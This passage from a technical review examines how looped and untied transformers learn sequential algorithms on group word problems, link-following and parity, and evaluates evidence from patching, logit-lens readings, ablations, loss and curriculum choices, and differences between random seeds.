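Sesodia and colleagues then used activation patching to check whether the network relied on these states. They gave it two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. After a given loop, they copied the vectors at the position just before the answer and at the answer's first digit from one prompt to the other. On six-hop questions, two of three runs always gave the answer to the prompt the vectors came from if the copying came after loop two or later. The third did so after loop six.

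So these vectors determine which walk the network completes. This doesn't show that each loop uses the current node to find the next one, because vectors that still held the start node, or already held the answer, would have the same effect.

A stricter test copied vectors between two prompts with different cycles. If the vectors held only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along the receiving prompt's links and ended at a node that neither prompt would give by itself. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, and then in at most 19 per cent of cases. The test therefore gives little support to the simplest account, in which the network passes only the current node from loop to loop. The vectors may also carry other information about the donor's cycle, such as some of its links.

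### A frontier that moves at the required speed

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer sequential pattern on the group word problem. They trained looped transformers under state supervision and decoded the outputs after every loop. The running products were correct up to some position, and that position advanced by a nearly constant number of elements per loop, which they call v. With v = 1, a network working on r0, r1, s0, s2 would get one more running product right in each loop.

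The speed depended on the number of loops in training. To finish n elements in T loops, a frontier has to advance at an average of at least n/T elements per loop. Zhang and colleagues varied this requirement and measured the speed that training produced:

| Loops for n elements | Required speed | Speed on S4 | Speed on A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
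| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

The law v ≈ n/T held closely except on A5, which has a larger multiplication table, when the required speed was highest. A faster frontier or a scan would have reduced the loss just as well. A scan that doubles its span each loop covers 32 elements in five loops, and the fewest loops allowed in the table is eight. S4 also has a constant-depth solution, but the models learned none of these faster methods.

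Parity was a partial exception because the frontier always moved at least 1 to 1.5 bits per loop, however many loops were available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention can combine a few bits as easily as one, so moving more slowly wouldn't simplify the rule.

The S4 networks in the table processed four elements per loop with a block of only two layers, so they can't have computed one product per layer. They must have merged some steps or computed some products in parallel. The computation is sequential from one loop to the next, with a small amount of parallel work within each loop.

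The frontier also predicts how accuracy changes with the number of loops. In a network trained on S5, the frontier moved one element per loop. On inputs of 32 elements, it would therefore have passed 25 per cent of the elements after 8 loops, 50 per cent after 16 and all of them after 32. The network got nearly the same shares of the running products right: 26, 51 and 99 per cent. Networks trained with fewer loops also improved when given extra ones, up to a point. The accuracy of one group of S4 networks, trained with about eight loops for 32 elements, rose from 69 per cent after eight loops to 97 per cent after 16, then fell to 78 per cent after 48.

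Patching supports the sequential interpretation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector at one position after a given loop and let the remaining loops run. Positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while the error spread to later positions. The boundary between unaffected and affected positions moved at the frontier speed they had measured separately. The unfinished states therefore depended on the earlier ones.

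### Why late loops reveal nothing

Researchers often test whether a loop matters by skipping it, or compare successive loops to see whether they do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues show that both tests fail once a network has finished its computation. Suppose a frontier settles 32 elements in 16 loops and the network then runs for 16 more. If its vectors have reached a fixed point, meaning the block returns them unchanged, skipping one of the last 16 loops can't affect the answer, and any two of those loops will look identical. The same would be true if the network had used a lookup table in the first loop.

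All 64 trained networks were perfect on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Fifty solved enough test examples to measure the effect of skipping a single loop. All 50 still solved every example they had solved before, so the test couldn't distinguish the networks that had learned a general method from the rest.

Their alternative is convergence time, the first loop at which a position's decoded output reaches its final value and stays there. They measure it only on inputs the network solves. If the longest convergence time stays flat as inputs get longer, the network is using a constant-depth method. Logarithmic growth indicates a scan, and linear growth indicates a sequential algorithm. To check the measure, they applied it to a parity network that received one new bit per loop and so had to work serially. Convergence time rose by exactly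 one loop per bit.

A network's output can converge after the network has already computed the answer, so convergence time gives only an upper limit on when the answer was computed. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim a mechanism only where patching results also support it.

### Did weight tying cause the frontier?

According to Zhang and colleagues, standard transformers learn parallel scans on these tasks, and weight tying switches them to the sequential frontier. Their evidence that weight tying causes this switch is weaker than their evidence for the frontier itself.

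They trained networks with an effective depth of 12 and varied how many sets of weights the layers used, from one (fully tied) to 12 (untied). They compared the networks both at equal width and at equal parameter count, which required narrowing the networks with more sets. The table gives the accuracy on 64 elements, averaged over three runs.

| | 1 set | 2 sets | 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, equal width | 21% | 27% | 26% |
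| S4, equal parameters | 21% | 28% | 15% |
| A5, equal width | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| A5, equal parameters | 10% | 15% | 5% |

At equal width, the fully tied network did worst on both groups. It beat the untied network only when both had the same number of parameters, which the untied network had to split among 12 sets of weights. On A5, the equal-parameter networks with three or more sets of weights didn't learn the task at all. This is consistent with the argument from copies, since each set needs its own version of a 60 × 60 multiplication table and has less room to store it. But Zhang and colleagues didn't look for a frontier in the untied networks, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm those networks used.

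The claim about scans in standard transformers relies on experiments by Liu and colleagues. The networks in those experiments, like the ones in which Li and colleagues identified scans, were too shallow for the sequential algorithm. A looped network may run for n loops or more, so comparing it with these networks confounds the effects of weight tying and depth. The S4 experiment with the lowest loop limit partly separates the two effects, because the frontier still appeared when eight loops of a two-layer block gave an effective depth of only 16 for 32 elements.

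Another possible explanation is that the looped networks couldn't locate the elements a scan needs, because most of them had no information about position. The frontier remained when Zhang and colleagues added learned position vectors, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But a looped scan must also use the right distance in each loop, and their networks had no built-in signal to distinguish one loop from another.

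### Restricting what the network can see

Forcing looped networks to compute sequentially does not always help, even if they tend to compute that way anyway. Zhang and colleagues revealed the input gradually, one element per loop. On parity, training succeeded, and the networks handled inputs four times as long as those in training. On A5 and S5, training failed, even with a loss after every loop on the running products up to that point. Some runs on A5 succeeded when the whole input was visible.

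Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frontier a network finds for itself is easier to learn than one imposed from outside, but they don't identify why. One possible but untested explanation is that a network that sees the whole input can prepare later elements well before the frontier reaches them, or combine a few of them in advance. When each element arrives only at its own loop, the network can't work ahead, and it has just three loops left after the last element appears. Parity may still be learnable under this constraint because flipping a bit is so simple.

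Another way to make a network use more layers is to limit how far information can travel in each layer. If attention could reach only one position back, information from the first of six elements would need five layers to reach the last position, so a three-layer scan would be impossible. The network still wouldn't have to compute the states in order, because it could pass the raw elements along and look up the whole answer in the final layer.

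Each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring positions. Neither Sesodia and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a limit on attention, but Zhang and colleagues compared their looped transformers with earlier results from recurrent convolutional networks on the running parity of a string of bits. After training on 32-bit strings, the convolutional networks solved 512-bit strings. Two of four looped transformers got at least 96 per cent of 128-bit strings entirely correct, and none solved 256-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues think that local connections force a frontier and protect it from interference by distant positions. The two kinds of network differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

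A narrow network can fail to learn even a single step, whichever algorithm it would use to combine steps. With vectors of 128 numbers, Zhang and colleagues' looped network hadn't learned to multiply a single pair of S5 elements after 40,000 training steps. With vectors of 256 numbers, it learned to do so in 6,500. The multiplication table for S5 has 14,400 entries, while the one for A5 has 3,600, and the narrower network learned the A5 table in about 4,000 steps. Neither group has a constant-depth solution under the usual conjecture, so the size of the table seems to have been the obstacle. Changing the order of training also overcame it.

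### Shared weights, different steps

A looped network applies the same weights in every loop, but to different vectors, so the loops needn't do the same thing. Wu, Hu and Zhang (*Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, 2026) trained two-layer blocks to follow links for eight hops, scoring only the final answer, and read out the predicted node after every loop. Among the eight-loop walks they show, one advanced mainly one node per loop and another mainly two. With only six loops, progress was irregular. Once a walk reached the answer, further loops left it there.

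To find out what determines the size of a step, they froze a six-loop network and trained a small linear map that altered its vectors just before one additional loop. The map treated each position separately, so it couldn't follow a link by itself. With a map trained for one hop, the extra loop moved one node past the answer in 99.6 per cent of cases. With a map trained for two hops, the same weights moved two nodes past it in 98.2 per cent. The weights evidently supported both steps, and the incoming vectors determined which one the loop took.

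Much of the selection between one-hop and two-hop steps happens in attention. Wu and colleagues tested this in three networks that showed both kinds of step. When they copied second-layer attention weights from a two-hop run into a one-hop run, two-hop answers rose from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. Copying in the other direction raised one-hop answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent.

In a related test, one prompt contained a link from C to D and another a link from C to E. The first run was about to follow the link from C, while the second was at a different node. Copying the first run's attention weights into the second run made it answer E in 77.8 per cent of cases. The copied weights selected the link that starts at C, and the second prompt supplied its destination. This is good evidence that a loop can advance by looking up the current node's link, which the patching by Sesodia and colleagues couldn't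 show.

The steps the linear map could produce depended on how the network was trained. Wu and colleagues also trained five pairs of eight-loop networks. The networks in each pair differed only in whether the loss scored the correct node after each loop or just the final answer. When the loss covered every loop, the map could produce a one-hop step in all cases but a two-hop step in only 13.2 per cent. For networks trained only on final answers, the figures were 66.5 and 50.5 per cent. When run for an extra loop, these networks kept the answer, while the others moved on to the next node.

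A regular cycle in a network's internal state can also wrongly suggest that it works step by step. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a looped network to give the parity of n bits after n loops. On the alternating input 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., its vector at the answer position cycled through four clusters, one per loop. The running parity of that input repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, so a network reading one bit per loop might produce a four-loop cycle.

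But in similar parity networks, Wu and colleagues found that accurate answers came in bands with a period of four loops, even on random inputs, whose running parity has no such period. A network that had read only the first n − 4 bits couldn't reliably compute the parity of all n. The cycle may therefore track the number of loops rather than the running parity. Wu and colleagues caution that the bands don't establish that the hidden vectors themselves oscillate.

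### A preference for steps or for repetition

Looping could favour sequential algorithms specifically, or it could make any rule that the network must use more than once easier to learn. The second explanation is enough to account for Kohli and colleagues' results. It also fits a property of gradients that Kaissis and colleagues describe. The gradient on shared weights is the sum of the contributions from every loop, so one training example can improve the same rule through several of its uses. The contributions can also cancel if different loops would benefit from different changes.

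On the group word problem, a preference for exact repetition would look almost the same as a preference for sequential computation, because the sequential rule repeats exactly and the scan doesn't. The speed law also fits a preference for exact repetition, since a block that handles fewer elements per loop has a simpler rule to learn, provided it has enough loops.

Following links is a better test because the doubling trick also repeats exactly. If every loop replaces the far end of each link with the node one link further on, the links cover two hops after one loop, four after two and eight after three. A looped network could learn this rule once, just like the one-hop rule. Yet most of the looped networks that Sesodia and colleagues probed advanced about one hop per loop when they had enough loops. This is some evidence for a preference for small steps, but doubling also needs an additional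 rule for distances such as seven hops, where the network must choose and combine links of one, two and four hops. Moving one hop at a time may therefore have been the easiest rule that worked for every distance.

Neither explanation implies that a network must learn one step per loop. Networks with few loops packed several steps into each, and in pretrained looped language models the reuse of weights can be hard to detect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a layer's effect on such a model's final output depended on when the layer ran, not on which weights it used. Using exactly the same weights in every loop can also limit a language model's performance. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) gave each loop a few weights of its own, and the benefit grew with the number of loops.

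## How the loss, the data and the curriculum change the algorithm

An experimenter can keep separate weights in each layer and still change the loss, the training examples or their order. Brendan Long tried several such changes on the triangle task and described the results in a LessWrong post in late April 2026. He needed small networks that certainly compute one step per layer, because he wanted to compare the internal vectors of looped networks with those of networks that have separate weights in each layer. The post is informal and doesn't include the number of successful runs. But his chains had at most six elements and his main networks had eight layers, so they had enough layers to run the sequential algorithm, unlike the networks in which Li and colleagues identified scans.

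### From signs to triangles

Long started by adapting the chains of plus and minus signs from the LEGO experiments for a network that reads from left to right. The network learned the task quickly and needed only one layer. He attributes this to the network counting the minus signs.

Counting all the minus signs works only for the last variable in a chain, but the question in the post's example is about an earlier one. The example is a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e, followed by a question about f. The chain runs a, b, e, f, d, c, so f comes fourth and its value is −1. The post gives +1, which is what counting both minus signs would give. This may be only a slip in the write-up. But if training did include questions about variables in the middle of a chain, counting all the minus signs would often have failed, and the network must have used another method.

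Long then moved to D3, because the order of the elements matters there. The options left are the sequential algorithm with its 36-entry table, a lookup table with 46,656 answers, the associative scan and the two-stage method. He writes as if only the first two were left, but the other two affect how to read everything that follows.

In his format, a marker separates consecutive elements, and a final marker prompts the network to answer. When running products appeared inside his networks, they appeared at these markers, not at the elements.

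### Random targets and states

Under every-token loss, Long's untied networks always learned what he took to be a lookup table, and his looped networks didn't learn the sequential algorithm either. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also gave their networks a target at every position, but those networks learned scans and moving frontiers. These results are compatible because the targets were different. For example, at the marker after r0, r1, s0, the target under state supervision is the running product, s1, while under every-token loss it is the next element, s2, which the network can't predict.

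Every-token loss penalises a network for letting the state affect its output. If the network gives the running product a probability of 90 per cent and each other element 2 per cent, its average loss at that marker is 3.28, compared with 1.79 if it gives every element the same probability. The network can still keep the state there, but it has to either store it in a form that the output step ignores or erase it in a later layer.

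Long suspects that something about this loss makes memorisation easier, but he didn't investigate what. The reason may be the competition for the markers, or it may be that the other predictions dilute the training signal from the answer. A chain of six elements involves 13 predictions, and only the last requires multiplication. If all of them count equally, the answer contributes one thirteenth of the loss, while the random elements add noise that training can't remove.

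The looped networks that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow cycles fit the first explanation. They developed staircases under every-token loss, but their intermediate nodes became readable at the position just before the answer. The target there is the answer, so storing a node didn't compete with predicting a random target. The tasks also differ in that the cycle prompts list the links and training began with single hops.

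In a control that isolates the effect of random targets, Li and colleagues first trained some models to predict the next element in sequences of random S3 elements, then trained them on the actual task. This didn't change how often the models learned each of the two mechanisms, so training on random targets beforehand seems harmless. If random targets caused the damage in Long's networks, it was probably because they competed with the answer during the same training.

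### Freeing the markers

With answer-only loss, the markers have no targets, and Long's results improved:

| Weights | Loss | Long's result |
|---|---|---|
| Untied | Every token | Lookup table, on his reading |
| Untied | Answer only | Partly sequential, in the last three layers, in some runs |
| Untied, examples weighted by length | Answer only, then every token | Sequential, in some runs |
| Looped | Answer only | Usually sequential |
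| Looped | Every token | Not sequential |

The network in the second row, which does all its work in the last three layers, may be merging steps, as Long supposes, or it may be running a parallel scan late. Computing five products at one per layer would take five layers, but a parallel scan of six elements needs exactly three.

The looped networks succeeded with answer-only loss and no weighting of examples. This is consistent with the argument that separate weights force a network to learn the multiplication table several times. However, "usually" and "in some runs" are impressions rather than counts, and Long didn't try every combination of weights, loss and data.

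Researchers don't train language models with answer-only loss, so Long added a second phase. He trained a network on answers alone until it was 100 per cent accurate, then switched to every-token loss until training settled. Networks that had learned the sequential algorithm in the first phase consistently kept it in the second, and also learned the right probabilities for the other tokens.

So the two losses differ in which solution training reaches from random weights, but not in which solutions are stable. Long speculates that a network trained only with every-token loss would eventually grok the sequential algorithm if it had enough data. His result is only weak evidence for this, because a solution can be stable once a network has it and still be almost impossible to reach from other weights.

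### How many short chains to include

Long took the idea of weighting examples from Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied questions that combine two stored facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, they found that a network is more likely to grok and generalise when the training data has a higher ratio of composed facts to single facts. This fits the argument that a rule becomes more efficient than memorisation as the number of answers to store grows. Kohli and colleagues later used about seven composed questions for every single fact in their experiments.

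In Long's data, a chain's weight was the square of its length, so lengths one to six appeared in the proportions 1:4:9:16:25:36. The effect depends on what one compares this with:

| | Long's weights | All lengths equally common | All sequences equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements (one product) | 4.4% | 16.7% | 0.06% |
| Six elements (five products) | 39.6% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Chains with several products, per chain with one | 21.5 | 4 | 1,554 |

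The weighting helped in combination with the switch of losses, but it isn't clear why. He doesn't say in the post which mix of sequences he started from, and he reports no other set of weights. If he started by drawing evenly from all possible sequences, the weights made single products nearly 70 times more common and gave the network a much clearer signal for one step. If he started by drawing each length equally often, the weights made single products rarer and long chains more common, which would work more like the factor that Wang and colleagues identified.

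### A staircase with some uneven steps

Long examined two untied transformers to show what his networks had learned. Each had eight layers, vectors of 96 numbers and six attention heads, and trained on the weighted data to compose six elements. Model A trained with loss on only the answer, then on every token, while model B trained with loss on every token throughout. Both were almost always right.

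He applied the logit lens at every marker to find the first layer where the running product stood out. The table compares his readings with the earliest layer where each method could have the product ready at its marker.

| Elements multiplied so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential algorithm, one product per layer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Associative scan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
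| Model A | 1 | 1 (weak) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | never | never | never | never | never | 3 |

Long describes six steps, but multiplying six elements takes only five products. At the first marker, the network has nothing to multiply and only has to copy the first element from the previous position, so two entries can share layer 1.

The looser count matters for model A. Long suggests that the model ran the sequential algorithm for four steps, used a combined lookup table for the fifth and then took one more sequential step. With five products, the last two appear where they would if the model computed one product per layer, while the products of three and four elements appear a layer late. This leaves a puzzle at layer 4, where the products of four and five elements both first appear, because a layer can't use one new product to compute another. Perhaps layer 4 combined the product of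 three elements with the next two, as Long thinks, which would take a table of 216 entries. Alternatively, the product of four elements may already have been present in layer 3 in a form that the logit lens missed. The lens also barely detected the correct product of two elements at layer 1, giving it a probability of only 26 per cent, against 17 per cent by chance.

Model B's answer starts to emerge at layer 3, which is too early for five products in a row. Even if Long numbers his layers from zero, only four layers would have run by that point.

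### What model B may have learned instead

Long concludes that model B memorised the answers. The timing doesn't show this, because three layers are also enough for a scan and two for the two-stage method. The absence of readable states is better evidence for a lookup table, since an ordinary scan would compute the product of the first two elements at the second marker. But every-token loss penalised model B for having that product in its output, where the logit lens would detect it. A scan also uses products that aren't running products, such as that of the third and fourth elements, and Long didn't test for these.

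Model B was probably large enough to store all the answers in a lookup table, though that doesn't make memorisation likely. Storing one of six answers for each of 46,656 sequences takes about 121,000 bits, and the first three layers held about 330,000 weights if their feed-forward parts had the usual width.

Leaving some sequences out of training would test whether a network uses a lookup table. If a network trained on 40,000 of the six-element sequences also answered the other 6,656 correctly, it couldn't be using a complete lookup table. If it got only about one in six of them right, it would almost certainly be using one. Long doesn't describe such a test. His evidence shows that model B doesn't compute one product per layer, but his claim that untied networks "always memorized" under every-token loss is an interpretation.

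### Removing the markers' vectors

The second test was an ablation. In a sequential algorithm, a network needs each running product only until the next marker has read it. Long calls the last layer where a product must be present its critical layer. When he set the markers' vectors to zero after their critical layers, both models stayed at about 100 per cent accuracy. When he zeroed them at the critical layers, model A's accuracy collapsed but model B's didn't.

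Model A had two exceptions. It partly recovered from the ablation at position 1 in Long's numbering, and it seemed to use a different algorithm at position 5, which fits the two products that appeared together in layer 4.

This is good evidence that model A reads from its markers on roughly the schedule of a sequential algorithm, and it is much stronger than the evidence from the logit lens. It shows less about what the markers contain, because zeroing a vector removes everything in it, including any unprocessed elements.

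Replacing the vector would be a sharper test than zeroing it, because the researcher could predict a specific new answer instead of only checking whether the original one breaks. Suppose the input is r0, r1, s0, s2, with the answer r2. The researcher replaces the second marker's vector with the one from an input that starts with s0, r0, whose product is s0. If the network passes its information about the first two elements through that marker, it should now compute s0·s0·s2 and answer s2.

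The ablation also can't identify model B's method, because any fast method, whether a table or a scan, would pass the same test. According to Long, the first product must exist by layer 2, and the later products have later critical layers. Model B had largely computed its answer by then.

Long concludes that training strongly disfavours sequential algorithms. His experiments show that a small untied transformer often doesn't learn the sequential algorithm, even when it has enough layers to do so and the chain is only six long. They don't show how much of this failure comes from the architecture, from random targets at the markers, or from a task small enough to memorise.

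### Steering by way of another task

Replacing the sign task with D3 was meant to remove a shortcut. Li and colleagues changed what a model had learned before it was trained on the task, which made it more or less likely to learn one shortcut.

Without preparatory training, the GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the scan and the parity-associative algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Training models first to say only whether the product was odd or even led both GPT-2 and Pythia models to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the scan.

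To push models the other way, they generated documents of 100 S3 elements from a mixture of four "topics", each of which favoured certain elements. A model can predict these documents better by using the frequency of each element so far. Models trained on this task first always went on to learn a scan. Random documents had no effect, so the statistical pattern must have mattered, not simply the training in next-token prediction.

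These small interventions have large effects, but the results have two limits. First, the researchers classified most of the models by how their accuracy changed with length after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing results. Second, both of the algorithms the models learned are largely parallel, and the models were too shallow for the sequential algorithm. Removing one shortcut makes a network more likely to learn the sequential algorithm only if it has enough layers and no other shortcut is easier to learn.

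### Learning one product before the chain

Other interventions make a single step easier to learn without removing the shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues tried this on S5, which has a large multiplication table. Under their normal curriculum, looped networks trained on sequences of up to four elements, then eight, 16 and 32, and none learned the task. They then added a stage of 20,000 training steps on pairs alone, so that a network could learn the table before it had to chain multiplications. All ten runs learned the task, and each got at least 92 per cent of sequences entirely right at twice the training length.

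The normal curriculum already included pairs, because under state supervision the target at the second position of every sequence is a single product. The longer first stage removed the pressure to learn longer products at the same time. Zhang and colleagues describe the failure as a deadlock between learning the table and learning to chain it. This resembles a D3 chain with half-reliable products, where improving one product hardly helps until the others are accurate.

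In the two S5 networks with reported speeds, the frontier still advanced by one element per loop. So the curriculum determined whether the network learned the task, but there is no sign that it changed the kind of algorithm. Practice on pairs might help an untied transformer less, because it could teach the multiplication table to only one layer.

A network can also start from weights that already carry out the whole algorithm. Zhang and colleagues took looped networks trained with as many loops as elements and retrained them with far fewer loops, about eight for 32 elements. They also did the reverse:

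| Group | Change in the number of loops | Runs that succeeded | Elements per loop, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Many to few | 4 of 4 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| S4 | Many to few | 4 of 4 | 1.0 → 2.4 |
| S4 | Few to many | 4 of 4 | 2.4 → 1.2 |

From random weights, only eight of 22 runs on A5 learned to chain products, even with the generous number of loops. A warm start therefore avoids the hardest part of the search. Like Long's switch from one loss to another, it suggests that the conditions under which a network learns an algorithm can be quite different from those under which it keeps one. The network keeps the algorithm after a warm start, but the algorithm's speed moves towards what the new number of loops requires.

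A network counts as successful here if it could chain products and handle lengths beyond those in training, even if its accuracy within the new limit was not high. On 32 elements of A5, the retrained networks computed 61 per cent of running products correctly after eight loops, 76 per cent after 12 and only 13 per cent after 48. Their frontier had become faster, but it worked only over a narrow range.

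### Prescribing the steps

The most direct approach is to make each step a training target. Liu and colleagues did this with a scratchpad, in which the network writes every state as a token, and added a bias in attention towards recent tokens. The network then needs only the state it has just written and the next input to find the next state, and both are recent. The bias discourages the shortcut of counting over the whole sequence, which would require distant tokens. Liu and colleagues report that this combination easily guides transformers to the iterative solution.

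The attention circuit that Cabannes and colleagues found also formed during training on data with every state written out. In both cases, the model performs the steps in sequence across tokens rather than layers.

A curriculum can start with written steps and delete them a few at a time, until the network has to answer in a single pass. The computation then has to happen inside the layers, but not necessarily in the order of the written steps. The network could learn a parallel scan instead.

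Training targets have to apply to particular layers to prescribe the order of steps inside a single pass. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to generate such targets. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. One of its programs computes the parity of a string of bits sequentially. Each position holds a bit and a flag that shows whether its parity is final, and only the first position starts as final. In each layer, a non-final position whose left neighbour is final combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit and becomes final. For the input 1, 0, 1, the values are 1, 1, 1 after the first layer and 1, 1, 0 after the second. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers, all with the same weights.

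Running the program on a training example produces a trace of every variable's value at every stage. Shaw and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce these traces. Unlike ordinary state supervision, a trace specifies when each state must appear, so a scan would no longer satisfy the loss. This was enough for the network to learn the intended algorithm in some cases, but the failures in others pointed to limits of the architecture, such as how it represented positions.

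The training data can also leave gaps that traces don't fill. Shaw and colleagues prove that if part of a program could be removed without changing any prediction on the training set, some of the compiled network's parameters can vary freely without affecting those predictions. In the triangle task, this would apply to the product s2·r1 if it never came up in training. A network could then match every trace and perform its steps in the right order, but still get that product wrong.

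Looped networks can be trained with a simpler version of layer-by-layer targets, a loss after every loop. This loss made the networks of Wu and colleagues follow one-hop steps more closely. But prescribing the steps doesn't always make them learnable. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the input one element per loop, their networks failed on A5 and S5 even with a loss after every loop.

There is also some evidence of what happens without this kind of guidance. Researchers use the CLRS benchmark to train networks, most of which operate on graphs, to imitate textbook algorithms. It provides hints that match each repetition of the network to one step of the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks without the hints, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the outcome as a drift towards parallel strategies. Because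 those networks never had the hints, the result doesn't imply that a network would give up a step-by-step method it had already learned. Long's model A kept its step-by-step method after he changed the loss.

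## How far the outcome depends on the random seed

Brendan Long's post doesn't include counts of successful runs. These counts matter because runs that differ only in their random seed can differ in whether the network learns the task, which algorithm it learns, and how well that algorithm works on inputs longer than those in training. A run can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Stuck after two elements

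On A5, runs tend either to learn the task or to fail almost completely. Zhang and colleagues trained 22 looped networks from random weights, and the 14 that failed never got past the second position. They could multiply one pair of elements but couldn't use the result in the next product.

The mean accuracy summarises such results badly because it can be far from the accuracy of any single run. On 32 elements, a stuck network gets the first two running products right and guesses the other 30, with a 1 in 60 chance of being right each time, so its accuracy is about 8 per cent. If the eight successful networks were perfect, the mean over all 22 would be 41 per cent.

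Zhang and colleagues saw the same two-peaked pattern on both of their machines. But the success rate of eight in 22 came from a limited amount of training, so some of the stuck networks may just have been slow. If a stuck network had the same chance of escaping at every training step, doubling the training would raise the success rate from 36 to 60 per cent.

Success rates also depend on how researchers define success. Sesodia and colleagues judge whether a run has solved the cycle task by its score on the last of five questions in each prompt. One looped run passed this check but got only 65 per cent of four-hop questions right when they came first in the prompt. The last question is easier because its start node may have come up before, and a network that only copies earlier answers scores about 36 per cent on it.

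### Same accuracy, different circuits

In experiments by Li and colleagues, the order of the training data alone could determine whether a network learned the scan or the parity-associative algorithm. Networks that learned the same algorithm could also differ. On S3, the parity-associative networks grouped the six states into three pairs, each with one even and one odd permutation. There are six ways to form such pairs, and Li and colleagues found no consistent choice of pairing across runs.

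Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar difference on a simpler task. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets of several types. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the last bracket still open. In most runs, the second layer's attention went almost entirely to that bracket. On the harder versions of the task, blocking this link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point. But one additional seed reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in the first layer instead.

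The same thing happened when they trained networks to match a verb to its subject. All four runs were over 99 per cent accurate. Blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance, but the fourth also carried some of the information through the first layer and failed only when the link was blocked in both. Someone who had tested only the fourth run might have concluded that the second-layer link didn't matter much. Both tasks depend on retrieving one item, so they don't show how often changing the seed leads a network to learn a parallel algorithm instead of a sequential one.

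The staircases in looped networks also vary between runs. Linear probes found successive nodes in most of the runs Sesodia and colleagues examined, but the logit lens followed every hop in only one run for each number of loops. The other runs may have stored the nodes in a form that the output step couldn't decode.

### Equal in training, unequal on longer inputs

The biggest differences between seeds often appear only when researchers test longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped networks to perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but on longer inputs the four runs of one design ranged from 10 to 95 per cent. In their separate test on running parity, two of the four networks trained on 32-bit strings got every 64-bit string right, and the other two got none right.

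That second result looks more extreme partly because a string counts as correct only if every output is right. If a network had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each of 64 outputs right, only about 4 per cent of its strings would be entirely correct.

Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) tried to reduce variation between seeds in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*. Each of their network's three layers combines short-range attention with a recurrent memory, unlike a standard transformer. The network updates this memory by adding an increment to an earlier value. They trained it to keep a running total, mod 5, of random digits from 0 to 4, using sequences of length 1 to 40 with the correct total as a target at every position.

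They then added attention to the top layer that uses the last 40 increments to slightly correct the new one. As a control, they instead widened the top layer's ordinary attention to 40 positions. The table gives the accuracy of the final total at length 80, where chance accuracy is 20 per cent.

| Seed | Baseline | Corrected increments | Wider attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 83.4% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
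| 43 | 85.6% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| 44 | 44.1% | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| 45 | 86.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| 46 | 33.1% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| 47 | 86.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 65.2% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 69.2% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Median | 83.4% | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 22.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 |

At length 40, every one of these runs was at least 96 per cent accurate, so the differences between seeds were almost invisible at the training lengths. Goo and colleagues emphasise that the correction narrowed the spread and kept a similar mean. However, while the two worst seeds improved a lot, the other five got worse, and the median fell by 15 points. Wider attention narrowed the spread even more, as they acknowledge, so the benefit isn't specific to correcting increments.

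The spread can also be small because every run fails. When Goo and colleagues widened the attention of the bottom layer instead, all three runs fell to about 19 per cent accuracy at length 80, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Good accuracy at length 80 doesn't guarantee good accuracy at greater lengths. Baseline seeds 42 and 43 were about equally accurate at length 80, but at length 160 their accuracies were 59 and 24 per cent.

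How long a sequence a model can handle depends partly on which algorithm it learns. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 elements of each sequence, then 25, 50 and 100. All five handled 25 elements perfectly. The two that went on to learn the scan could extend what they had learned from 25 elements to 50, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm couldn't.

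### Spotting the successful runs

Li and colleagues could predict a model's algorithm early in training by checking whether it learned parity before the exact state. Zhang and colleagues studied trained networks instead. They used 16 seeds for each of three tasks and compared measurements at the training lengths with accuracy on longer inputs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the runs in the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

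| Measurement | S4 | A5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a 32-element input the frontier finishes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Speed of the frontier | 0.87 | not available | 0.38 |
| Similarity of vectors in successive loops | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive loops' responses to small changes | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
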